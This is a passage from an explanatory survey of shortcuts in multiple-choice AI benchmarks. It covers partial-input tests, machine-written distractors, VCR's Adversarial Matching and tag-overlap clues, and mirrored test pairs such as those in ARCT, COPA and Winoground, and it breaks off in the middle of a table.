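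Their repair tool, GroundAttack, replaces the distractors with machine-written ones. A vision-language model describes the image or video. A language model then uses the description, the question and the correct answer to write 128 wrong answers. The tool sorts these into four groups by meaning and uses a model similar to CLIP to pick the answer in each group that best matches the image. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

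| Benchmark and distractors | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, original | 62.31% | 79.56% |
| NExT-QA, GroundAttack | 25.58% | 50.36% |
| MMStar, original | 40.00% | 62.53% |
| MMStar, GroundAttack | 33.13% | 51.80% |

On NExT-QA, the score without the question fell most of the way to chance (20%), and the gain from including the question grew from about 17 to 25 points. On MMStar, a benchmark of image questions, that gain shrank from about 23 to 19 points. The new MMStar items are harder, but they don't depend more on the question.

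It is also unclear how much of the added difficulty is legitimate. Chao and colleagues had people answer their new items, but Zhang and colleagues did not. If some of the new distractors are acceptable answers, a model will lose points for choosing them. GroundAttack also lacks the main protection of answer reuse, because its distractors are never used as correct answers and may have a recognisable style. And because it selects distractors that closely match the image, a solver might learn to avoid the closest match. Without the question, one of the five models scored 18.41% on the new NExT-QA items, slightly below chance. That would be consistent with avoiding the closest match, but it might have other causes.

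Hand-written distractors don't avoid the problem either. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe how they screened PoVisLE, their benchmark of Polish language and culture, for this shortcut. They gave models the image and options without the question, and reviewed any multiple-choice item that the models solved more than about 60% of the time. They then replaced distractors, added options or turned the item into an open question.

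In the finished benchmark, six leading model configurations still got between 39.50% and 55.99% of multiple-choice items right without the question, only 5 to 17 points below their scores with both the image and the question. Without the image, they scored between 4.35% and 29.08%. The scoring was stricter than ordinary accuracy because a model had to choose correctly with the options in every rotated order. Random guessing would succeed on 0.38% of items. Models may still be able to answer without the question partly because of the 60% threshold, which lets through items that half of the models can solve that way.

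### Twenty-three benchmarks compared

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, applied a version of the partial-input test to 23 visual benchmarks. They replaced the image or question with one from another item and kept the original options. They didn't use a blank image or empty question because either is unlike a model's normal input and may cause odd behaviour. Replacing both the image and the question gave a baseline for comparison. Their main results come from a majority vote among three models of different sizes.

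This method has its own drawback, since an unrelated question might mislead a model that would have done well with no question. However, models often seem to ignore the unrelated one. In one example, Madaan and colleagues paired an image with a question about the air temperature on a cold, rainy day. The options were "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both noted that the question didn't fit but chose "sour" because it matched the image.

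Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the image and the question overall. Two of these, POPE and MME, contain yes/no questions with opposite answers about the same images, much like mirrored pairs. On the other benchmarks, models often did well with the image or the question missing. Given the question and an unrelated image, they scored 35 points above the baseline on AI2D, a set of diagram questions, and 26 points above it on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. *MMGist* (2026) similarly reports that language models answered 66.7% of AI2D items correctly without the diagrams.

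Benchmarks designed to require the image could often be answered without the question. On MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, models scored 41 points above the baseline when given the image and an unrelated question. Madaan and colleagues conclude that designers made the question less necessary by concentrating on making the image necessary. Chao and colleagues had already found the same trade-off on a small scale. Using wrong options taken from similar questions lowered the score without the image from 58.2% to 40.7%, but the score without the question was still 55.0%.

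The problem persisted in larger and newer models. On the Chinese version of MMBench, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 76% normally and 68% with an unrelated question. A model with 34 billion parameters scored 85% and 73%, and Qwen3-VL, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, scored 88% and 75%. Better models recognise more of what is in an image, so they also benefit more from distractors that don't match it.

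Benchmark averages can also hide shortcuts. On a set of questions about COCO photographs, one of the four sets that seemed to need both the image and the question, models given an unrelated image scored close to the baseline overall. But they scored 54% on questions about the relative location of objects, against a baseline of 32%, and 4% on counting questions, against a baseline of 22%. These differences largely cancelled out in the average.

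### Whether success on partial input is a flaw

People scored 75.3% on Visual7W without seeing the questions, probably because they could often guess them. Models might be doing the same, as in the example of the soda can and recycling. If so, a high score on partial input would partly reflect ability.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) had language models infer a text-only question from its options and then answer the inferred question. This sometimes worked, but not often enough to explain all of the models' success when the question was removed. They left open the possibility that the rest came from superficial patterns.

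In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 items in each of three text benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning first improved scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

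They then classified the strategies in 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC from three models. Some were superficial, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But models also recalled relevant facts, eliminated options that were false statements, and guessed the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original's meaning in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. On MMLU, a set of questions on academic subjects, the figures were 77% and 13%.

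This is good evidence that models can reconstruct a question and that doing so helps them, but it doesn't show how much of their success comes from it. Models that guessed a question were no more likely to be right overall than those that didn't, so a guess helped only when it was accurate. The items may also have been in some models' training data, though no guess matched the original wording exactly. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in several ways, such as duplicating the correct option to see whether the model would mention it or change its answer. They found no sign of concealment, but treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

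Reading a model's reasoning can still help designers find faulty items. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. An item would not need this correction if the model had answered it by inferring the question.

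Whether this distinction matters for a visual benchmark depends on what the score is meant to show. A model that infers the question from the image and options has shown some understanding of both. But its correct choice gives no evidence that it can read and act on the actual question, and a benchmark made up of such items can't distinguish a model that uses the question from one that ignores it. The CLIP result shows that matching alone, without inferring questions, is enough to score 42.1% on the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

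A model that could ignore part of an item may not do so when it has the whole item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. On SNLI, a large NLI dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 70% right, compared with 91% with both sentences.

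One study took items that a simple shortcut could solve and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, the original premise has her walking an ox in a green field, and the new one has her riding it through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong. On 600 such items from SNLI and a related dataset, the model given both premise and hypothesis got at least 75% right for every type of change except from "leaves it open" to "supports", where it got 42%. So the model used the premise most of the time, even though its training data hadn't forced it to.

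Srikanth and Rudinger describe high partial-input scores as a warning sign, but not proof, that a model may be ignoring part of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested this on more tasks and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data. A partial-input model's score can't show whether a particular full-input model does so. To find out, researchers have to change the part that the partial-input model didn't see and check whether the full-input model's answer changes.

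### What a chance-level score leaves open

A partial-input score near chance doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may appear only when the parts are combined. Feng and colleagues built an artificial example from SNLI by adding a code letter to each sentence. "A" in the premise with "B" in the hypothesis meant "supports", "A" with "D" meant "leaves it open" and "A" with "F" meant "contradicts". They arranged the other pairs similarly, so that neither letter revealed the answer by itself. In the strictest version, which consists only of the code letters, a solver can't beat chance from one letter but can get every item right from both, without understanding any language.

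A milder version appears in the real dataset. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.10%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had failed, which researchers would normally have classed as hard. In one item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The word doesn't indicate whether the boy is crying, but children who look at cameras in the training data are usually smiling, so the model correctly chose "contradicts".

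A low score may also just mean that the solver was too weak. SWAG, a test about how everyday situations continue, uses wrong endings chosen because they fooled a group of simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues point out that BERT, a stronger language model, then solved the test easily with the full input.

The repaired Visual7W items have the same kind of combined shortcut. For example, a photograph might show a dog running in a park, with the question "What animal is running?" The similar-question distractors are "cat", "horse" and "tiger", and the same-image distractors are "grass", "sunny" and "a red ball". Four of the options are animals and four fit the photograph, but only "dog" does both. A solver can find it with an object detector and a list of animals, without working out which animal is running. The verb would matter if the options included a second animal that was asleep in the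 photograph, but the repair can offer that animal as a same-image distractor only if it is the answer to another question about the photograph.

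## Word overlap and edited answers in Visual Commonsense Reasoning

VCR is a large dataset that uses equal reuse and adds several other safeguards. Workers wrote one to three questions about each film still, with an answer to each question and a *rationale* explaining why the answer is right. They referred to people by tags such as "person1", which point to numbered regions of the still. In one task, a model chooses among four answers. In the other, it gets the question with its correct answer and chooses among four rationales. The designers used Adversarial Matching to find the wrong options for both tasks.

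### How Adversarial Matching works

A good distractor is relevant to the question but isn't a second correct answer. *From Recognition to Cognition* describes a separate model for each requirement.

The designers trained the relevance model, a version of BERT, to tell whether an answer belongs to a question, giving it the real answer a quarter of the time and a random answer otherwise. The similarity model, a sentence-comparison network called ESIM+ELMo, estimates whether one answer implies another. The designers checked both directions and kept the higher estimate. For example, "she is dancing at her wedding" implies "she is dancing", but not the reverse, and a person could accept either as an answer to the same question.

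For question i and a candidate answer j, borrowed from another question, the two estimates give a weight:

W = log(relevance of j to question i) + λ × log(1 − similarity of j to the correct answer).

λ sets how heavily similarity to the correct answer counts against a candidate. Ranking candidates by this weight is the same as ranking them by relevance × (1 − similarity)^λ. Suppose the question is why a man is running, and the correct answer is that he is about to miss his train. One candidate, "he is late for the train", has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.9. Another, "he is training for a race", has a relevance of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the race answer ranks higher. With λ = 0.1, they are about 0.48 and 0.40, so the near-duplicate of the correct answer ranks higher.

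To set λ, the designers had workers answer 100 items at each candidate value. The designers chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, where workers got roughly 90% right. Higher values would have made the test easier for both people and models.

The designers assigned distractors by *maximum-weight bipartite matching*, which pairs every question with one borrowed answer, uses every answer exactly once, and makes the total weight as high as possible. If each question instead took the candidate with the highest weight, bland answers such as "he is happy" could become distractors in hundreds of items. The designers ran the matching three times to get three distractors per question, so each answer is a distractor exactly three times. After the first round, the similarity term covers every option already in the item, so the distractors also differ from each other.

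With matching alone, an answer about "person5" would be easy to reject if the still showed only three people. A program therefore replaces the tags in each candidate answer with tags from the new still before scoring it. Sometimes it picks a tag from the new item's question or correct answer, and otherwise it picks one at random. This can produce nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1", but the designers expected the relevance model to give higher scores to replacements that made sense.

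Pronouns could also reveal the correct answer. If a question is about a woman and three of the options say "he", a model only needs to recognise her gender. The designers sorted the answers into buckets of about 3,000, according to whether they contained a female pronoun, a male pronoun or neither, and matched only within a bucket. They also separated question types such as "who" and "what" to help keep answers of the wrong type out of an item. For rationales, they grouped items by average word vectors instead. The buckets also reduced the number of comparisons, since the two models would otherwise have had to compare about 26,000 questions and answers with each other in every fold.

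The designers split the data by film into 11 folds and matched answers to questions only within each fold, so answers from training questions could not become wrong options for test questions. For each fold, they also trained the relevance model only on the other folds.

These steps use nothing from the image except the list of detected objects. The relevance model takes the question and the candidate as input, with gender-neutral names in place of the person tags. It can therefore give a high score to a distractor that suits the question but mentions things that aren't in the image.

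### The scores in 2019

The designers tested BERT without the image and tested their own model, R2C, with it. R2C uses BERT to process the text and links each tag to its region of the still. The table gives accuracy on the test set. For rationales, "question" includes the correct answer.

| Solver and information | Answers | Rationales |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, options only | 27.7% | 26.2% |
| BERT, question and options | 53.9% | 64.5% |
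| R2C, image, question and options | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| People, image, question and options | 91.0% | 93.0% |

Adversarial Matching left BERT barely able to beat chance from the answer choices alone. But when BERT also had the question, its margin above chance was 72% of R2C's on answers and 93% on rationales. Removing R2C's visual features also made less difference on rationales, where its validation score fell from 67.2% to 63.2%, than on answers, where it fell from 63.8% to 53.1%.

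TVQA, a set of five-option questions about television clips, has human-written distractors. BERT scored 45.0% on it from the options alone and 47.4% with the question. On VCR, which reuses correct answers as distractors, adding the question nearly doubled BERT's score. Reuse removed most of the information in the options alone, but BERT could get much more by comparing them with the question.

BERT had to learn part of this link from VCR itself. When the designers trained it on 9,848 items instead of 212,923, its score when given the question and options fell to 39.9% on answers and 50.9% on rationales. A small training set can make a benchmark look less exploitable than it is.

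The designers suggest that rationales leak more because the similarity penalty makes the four options very different, so one of them often reads as the best justification. But the penalty is slight at λ = 0.01, where a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 loses only about 2% of its relevance. Another possible reason is that the model has more text to match, since rationales average 16 words and it also has the correct answer to compare them with.

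The image also helps a model choose the correct option without the question. R2C scored 48.3% on answers when the designers removed the question from its input, and 43.5% on rationales when they removed both the question and the correct answer.

### Counting shared tags and words

People who answer in full sentences tend to repeat words from the question, so an answer borrowed from another question tends to repeat that question's words instead. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, give the example "What does person1 think of person2's dress?" The correct answer is that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, which repeats both person tags and the word "dress". One distractor, "She does not approve", repeats none of them.

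Ye and Kovashka found that the correct answer shared the most tags with the question in 67.8% of items. For rationales, the figure was 65.2%. Random tag replacement probably contributes to this, since it can produce a distractor about someone the question doesn't mention.

These figures suggest that a solver could score about 68% by counting tags. But according to the study's code page, *VCR-shortcut-effects-study* (yekeren), a script that counts the overlap between question and options scored only 29%, against 25% by chance. The same page also lists more than 65% of correct options as having the most overlapping tags.

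Ties could explain the difference. The code page lists six questions with their options, and the edits to those options reveal the correct one. The table below shows how many options repeat the question's tag or group of tags.

| Question | Options that repeat the tags | Is the correct answer one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is person2 going? | 3 | Yes |
| How is person1 feeling? | 4 | Yes |
| How does person1 feel right now? | 3 | Yes |
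| What do person2 and person3 appear to be doing? | 2 | Yes |
| What is person1 planning on doing? | 1 | No |
| What are person1 and person2 feeling? | 2 | No |

In four of the six items (67%), the correct answer ties with at least one other option for the highest overlap. A solver that picked the option with the highest overlap and broke ties at random would get about 24% of the six items right on average. Six items can't establish the rate for the whole dataset, but they show how both published figures could be true. If the 67.8% includes ties, items where the correct answer ranks first would typically have two or three options tied for first place.

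In *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) broadened the count to n-grams of one to three words. They report that the correct answer shared more n-grams with the question than any distractor did in 66.29% of items, and that a distractor shared more than the correct answer in 29.16%. Their formula excludes ties, so the remaining 4.55% would be ties. They also give 66.29% as the accuracy of a solver that follows simple rules such as choosing the option with the most overlap, and say a rule based on tags alone would score 66.15%.

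Ties can't explain the gap between these accuracies and the script's 29%, and there are reasons to doubt the accuracies. A rule that scored 66% without training or an image would beat R2C and, by 12 points, the text-only BERT, even though BERT had over 200,000 examples from which to learn the same rule. It would also be surprising to find so few ties. Wang and colleagues report that correct answers had an average of 2.02 matches with the question and image, against 1.8 for distractors, and counts that small should often be equal.

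At least one of their other results doesn't fit the formula either. For SNLI-VE, a dataset about whether a sentence follows from an image, the two percentages, 69.77% and 45.40%, add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if each item can count towards only one. The 66.29% may therefore include some ties, or Wang and colleagues may have counted overlap in a way that matches neither their formula nor the script. Without a recount, 29% is the more cautious estimate of what counting alone can achieve.

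Tests with partial inputs also support a strong link between question and answer, independently of these counts. Wang and colleagues trained UNITER, a model designed for images and text, which scored 67.20% with only the question and options, well above BERT's 53.9%, and 59.28% with only the image and options. When only the items that these partial-input models answered with more than 90% confidence are counted, the share in which the correct answer has the most overlap with the question rises from 66.29% to 78.11%. However ties are treated, this suggests that overlap correlates with the clues the models use.

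### Swapping tags and pronouns

Ye and Kovashka edited the answer options in the validation set to test whether models with the full input relied on matching tags. They replaced people's tags in the correct answer with pronouns, and changed pronouns and other people's tags in the distractors to the tag from the question.

For the question "Where is person2 going?", the correct answer changed from "person2 is going into the store" to "He is going into the store". One distractor changed from "person1 is going to the bathroom" to "person2 is going to the bathroom". R2C chose the store answer before the edits and the bathroom answer afterwards.

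Four models lost accuracy on the 16,154 questions about a single person. One was R2C, built by VCR's designers, and the other three were later systems that did well on VCR.

| Model | Answers after the edits | Points lost | Rationales after the edits | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 58.5% | 6.0 | 62.0% | 5.8 |
| HGL | 66.1% | 3.7 | 64.5% | 6.3 |
| TAB-VCR | 65.4% | 5.1 | 66.3% | 6.1 |
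| B2T2 | 63.3% | 6.6 | 64.9% | 4.2 |

The average loss was about 5 points on answers and 6 on rationales. On 3,657 questions about groups, it was about 2 points on answers and 1 on rationales. Ye and Kovashka suggest that writers use "they" for groups because listing everyone is tedious, so tags are a weaker clue in those items.

The edits also change what some distractors claim, so they don't isolate the effect of the shortcut. A sentence about person1 going to the bathroom doesn't answer a question about person2, but the edited sentence does, and it may be true. Ye and Kovashka assumed that the distractors had so little to do with the image that it seldom mattered whom they mentioned. They don't report testing this assumption by having people answer the edited items.

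The edits also reverse the clue, so the correct answer now tends to have a pronoun and the distractors tend to have the question's tag. When Ye and Kovashka trained B2T2 with edited items, it scored 78.8% on the edited single-person questions, compared with 63.3% after normal training. Its score on the original validation set fell from 68.5% to 67.0%. The model had apparently learned the reversed pattern, so adding these edits to a training set would replace one shortcut with another.

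A loss of about 5 points is therefore evidence that the models used the tags, but not an exact measure of how much. It is also far too small for tag matching to explain most of their success. In the edited items, the distractors have the matching tags and the correct answer usually doesn't, so a model that chose the option with the most matching tags would do very badly, yet all four models still scored at least 58%.

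Wang and colleagues later tested newer models on a set with the same kind of edits. VL-BERT scored 75.51% on the standard validation set and 71.13% on the edited one, UNITER scored 76.72% and 73.84%, and VILLA scored 78.28% and 75.43%. The two sets contain different items, so these gaps of about 3 to 4 points may partly reflect differences in question difficulty.

### Masking one word per option

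Ye and Kovashka's other experiment could change any part of an option, not only references to people. They used a trained B2T2 model to find the word, tag or punctuation mark in each option whose removal would most mislead that model. In the correct answer, this was the one that most supported choosing the answer, and in a distractor it was the one that most supported rejecting it. They replaced each one with a blank and gave the same edited items to all four models.

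R2C, HGL and TAB-VCR each lost 14 to 15 points on answers, while B2T2 lost about 32, falling from 68.5% to 37.0%. Losses on rationales ranged from 18 to 34 points. B2T2 lost the most in both tasks, probably because another copy of B2T2 had chosen the blanks. The other three models' results therefore better indicate how widely the weakness is shared.

Many of the blanks removed little meaning. About a quarter replaced person tags, and others replaced full stops, pronouns or words such as "is". Ye and Kovashka see this as a sign that the models base their choices on trivial details. They acknowledge that masking can change the meaning, for example by removing "not" or "yes", but say these two words account for only about 2% of the blanks.

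The procedure also removed other important words. In the item that asks how person1 is feeling, the distractors originally said that person1 was amused, very scared or uncomfortable with person3. The procedure blanked out "amused", "scared" and "uncomfortable", so a reader could no longer reject these options for naming the wrong feeling. The correct answer, about being upset and disgusted, lost only its subject. The 20 most frequently masked words and marks account for 45% of the blanks, and the rest cover a much wider vocabulary that includes words like these.

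The losses don't show how much accuracy came from shortcuts. Even a model that understood every word would lose some accuracy, because the procedure uses the answer key to find the most damaging change to each option. Ye and Kovashka say they were more interested in which words mattered than in the size of the drop.

The same problem affects the reverse experiment, which kept only a few of the selected words or marks and blanked out everything else. With three left in each option, R2C scored 65.9%, slightly more than its 63.8% with the full options. B2T2 scored higher, with 75.0% from three and 80.4% from five. These results don't prove that three words are enough, because the selected words carried information from the answer key.

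Masking helped somewhat as a training method. Ye and Kovashka blanked out random words in the training answers, starting with 30% of them and gradually reducing the share. This raised B2T2's score from 68.5% to 69.9% on the original items and from 63.3% to 65.9% on the single-person questions with swapped tags. On the items with one damaging blank per option, the score rose from 37.0% to 54.5%, though some of that gain may come from practice with blanks.

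### Distractors that resemble each other

Wang and colleagues found another possible clue when they used numerical summaries of the sentences to measure how close the options were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.31 between a correct answer and its distractors, and 0.36 between the distractors. A solver might therefore find the correct answer by picking the option least like the others, without knowing the question.

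The equal-reuse proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to solvers that judge each option separately. Adversarial Matching penalises similarity between distractors as well as similarity to the correct answer, so the difference probably has another cause. It may arise because the relevance model selected all three distractors to suit the same question, while the person who wrote the correct answer could also see the image and include details from it.

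The difference between the averages is small, and the averages don't show how often the odd one out is correct. Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a RoBERTa language model on the options alone. It scored 51.84% on answers and 58.39% on rationales, compared with 27.7% and 26.2% for BERT in the original tests.

RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points or more. If RoBERTa received all four options together, it could have compared them, unlike a solver that scores each option separately. Wang and colleagues don't describe the input in enough detail to settle this. Repeating the test with both input formats would show whether Adversarial Matching leaves a large answer-only shortcut or the result comes from something specific to their setup.

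Distractors also tend to mention things that don't belong in the scene. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge how many n-grams in each option of 100 VCR items were unrelated to the question or image. The average was 1.14 per distractor and 0.18 per correct answer. One would expect this gap from a matching procedure that barely uses the image.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by adding the image to the weight formula. They used CLIP to score how well each candidate matched regions of the image, then had ChatGPT refine the best candidates into new distractors. When they retrained the partial-input models, accuracy fell from 51.84% to 46.52% with only the options, from 67.21% to 61.98% with the question and options, and from 59.28% to 56.38% with the image and options. All three scores were still more than 20 points above chance. Because ChatGPT rewrites the candidates instead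 of reusing them exactly, a distractor is also no longer guaranteed to be a correct answer elsewhere.

Another of their results suggests models with the full input don't depend heavily on these shortcuts. They selected about 2,700 validation items whose options had similar amounts of overlap and which their partial-input models couldn't answer correctly with much confidence. With the full input, VL-BERT scored 72.84% on these items, only 2.7 points below its score on the whole validation set. UNITER's score was 1.7 points lower on these items than on the whole set.

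### Reused distractors in PMR

*Premise-based Multimodal Reasoning* (Dong, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared reused and human-written distractors on the same film stills. Its dataset, PMR, takes images from VCR and adds a premise to each, such as "person4 is very friendly". The model must choose which of four actions will follow.

In the human-written items, the four options combine two contrasts. In one item, person2 wears either a cap or a white coat, and person4 either gives up a window seat for person2 or refuses to. The still shows what person2 is wearing, and the premise indicates how person4 will behave, so the model needs both the still and the premise to choose the correct option.

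Dong and colleagues doubled the dataset by making a second version of each item, with correct actions from other items as distractors. When they chose these distractors with VCR's method, VL-BERT got every test item right. They think the similarity penalty pushed the distractors so far from the correct action that they became easy to spot.

A perfect score can't be typical of Adversarial Matching, since VL-BERT scored only about 75% on VCR itself. Something in this version seems to have revealed every correct answer. The similarity penalty may have been responsible, but Dong and colleagues don't report the value of λ or a test with only the penalty removed. The result shows that following VCR's method on new data doesn't guarantee a difficult test.

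The final dataset drops both the similarity penalty and the one-to-one matching. The tags in each candidate action were replaced with random ones, and the three actions that then scored as most relevant to the premise became the distractors. The random tags were expected to make most borrowed actions wrong in their new items. In a check of 50 items, people chose the correct action 86% of the time.

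Without one-to-one matching, an action can serve as a distractor any number of times. BERT scored 41.9% on these items when given only the actions, far above its 27.7% on VCR. A likely reason is that some actions are reused more often than others, though Dong and colleagues don't report how often each action appears.

They then trained the smaller version of VL-BERT on each kind of item and tested it on both.

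| Training items | Score on reused distractors | Score on human-written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Reused distractors | 80.2% | 22.8% |
| Human-written distractors | 37.4% | 75.4% |
| Both | 66.4% | 70.7% |

After training on reused distractors, VL-BERT scored 80.2% on new items of the same kind but slightly below chance on the human-written ones. The best of the six combinations of model and size that Dong and colleagues tested with the full input did better, reaching 35.8% on the human-written items after the same training.

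The premise mattered less with the reused distractors. ERNIE-ViL, another model for images and text, scored 83.6% on items with these distractors when given the premise and 75.5% without it. When trained and tested on items with human-written distractors, it scored 79.9% with the premise and 56.6% without it. A model can reject many reused actions because they don't fit the image, but the human-written distractors often differ from the correct action only in a detail of clothing or in how someone behaves.

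Not all of the gap in VL-BERT's scores is evidence of a shortcut, because training on the human-written items also transferred poorly, with a score of 37.4% on the reused ones. The two kinds of distractor seem to test different skills, so a high score on one kind is weak evidence of ability on the other. Training on both kinds gave reasonable scores on both, but lower on each than training on that kind alone.

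### Later scores and solving items together

In Wang and colleagues' tests, VILLA, a model from 2020, scored 78.28% on VCR's answers and 82.20% on its rationales. It got both right in 64.34% of items, compared with 85.0% for people in the original study. VILLA is much older than today's general-purpose models, so this gap doesn't show how current models would do. Recent scores labelled "VCR" may also be for a different benchmark, Visual Caption Restoration, which *VCR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced under the same abbreviation.

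VCR's reuse of correct answers as wrong options could also help a solver that sees many items together. According to the VCR readme (2018), the annotations record which item each option came from and which round of matching added it, with round 0 for the correct answer. In the training and validation files, this record therefore identifies the correct answer. The designers removed the labels and some other information from the test file.

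A solver could still identify most copies of each answer by ignoring the tags and matching sentences that are otherwise the same. It could then run the designers' algorithm in reverse by scoring how well each option suits its question and finding the set of choices that uses each answer once and has the highest total score.

As in any test that reuses every answer equally often, elimination alone wouldn't identify the correct answers, because each of the three rounds of matching produced a complete false answer key that also uses each answer once. But a text-only model gets 53.9% of items right when it answers each one separately, so its predictions provide some evidence about every option. Combining that evidence across thousands of linked items could raise its score.

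According to VCR's leaderboard page, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, teams email in their predictions, so they can process the test items jointly before submitting. The organiser may refuse to score a team that cheats. The VCR experiments described above all score items one at a time, so they don't measure how much joint solving would add.

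## Mirrored pairs and scoring by pair

Editing an answer option in VCR could remove a clue, change the option's meaning or do both, which made the drop in accuracy hard to interpret. Mirrored pairs avoid this problem by keeping both options the same and changing the context so that the other option becomes correct. Each pair is therefore a controlled test of whether a model uses the context.

### Arguments and everyday causes

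Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used mirrored items to investigate a suspiciously high score. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model is given a claim, a reason for it and two possible *warrants*, which are background assumptions that connect the reason to the claim. It must pick the warrant under which the reason supports the claim. BERT's best run reached 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people, even though the task had only 1,210 training items.

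Much of this came from the wording of the warrants. In 64% of items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that such clues explain all of the 77%.

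The sum is weak evidence because it relies on the best run in each condition and assumes that the gains can be added together. The median run scored 67.5% with the warrants alone and 57.4% with the reason added. The mirrored test is more convincing. By design, the wrong warrant with the same reason supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes the wrong warrant correct. The table below paraphrases one example.

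| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google |

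After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50.4% on a test that contained both versions of each item, and its best run reached 53.3%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

This result shows that BERT didn't use the claim after that particular training, but it might still be able to learn to use it. When Niven and Kao also included mirrored items in the training data, BERT scored above chance. They attribute this to word patterns that link claims to warrants, which mirroring doesn't remove. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reports that its simpler neural models did no better than guessing after training on both original and mirrored items.

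Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, reached a more favourable conclusion about BERT on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. In one item, a stain came out of a shirt, and the model must choose between "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt" as the cause. In the mirrored item, with the same options, the shirt no longer has a hole, so "I patched the shirt" is correct.

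COPA's options also contained clues. RoBERTa scored 59.6% after training on the options alone. Kavumba and colleagues therefore had fluent English speakers write a mirrored item for each of the 500 training items, and called the result Balanced COPA. They left the 500 test items unchanged but split them into 190 "easy" items, which the options-only model got right in all three training runs, and the remaining 310 "hard" items.

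| Model and training items | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT, balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Balanced training nearly eliminated the difference between BERT's scores on easy and hard items. This suggests that BERT had been using the clues in the options but could do about as well overall without them. Some of the change may come from the extra data, since the balanced set is twice as large. When trained on only half of it, BERT still scored 4 points higher on easy items than on hard ones.

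The two studies also mirrored different parts of the data. Niven and Kao's main result comes from mirrored test items, on which a model scores lower if it relies on the old clues. Kavumba and colleagues mirrored the training items, which makes those clues less useful during training. Their test set still contained the clues, so results on it don't show how a model would do on a mirrored test.

COPA also has strong links between context and option. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa averaged 78% after the words in each option were shuffled. A model can still connect "stain" with "bleached" in a scrambled sentence. The paper treats such links as superficial clues, but knowing that bleach removes stains is also part of what COPA is meant to test.

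### Winoground

Thrush and colleagues applied the mirrored design to both images and captions in Winoground. Four experts wrote the captions and chose photographs from Getty Images for its 400 groups. The two captions in a group differ only in word order, so one might describe a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. A model that only recognises trees and shopping carts can't tell which caption belongs to which photograph.

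The table shows how often people and three of the models matched both images, both captions or the whole group correctly.

| | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.25% | 20.5% | 14.25% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.67% |

All three models beat chance at choosing captions but not at choosing images. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the models may process text better than images, or that the two have different biases. *BiVLC* (2024) introduced another test in both directions and also found that models did worse at choosing images, while people showed no such imbalance.

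Models can score low on Winoground for reasons other than failing to understand word order. Diwan and colleagues labelled each group with any other features that might affect its difficulty, and a group could have several labels.

| Feature | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
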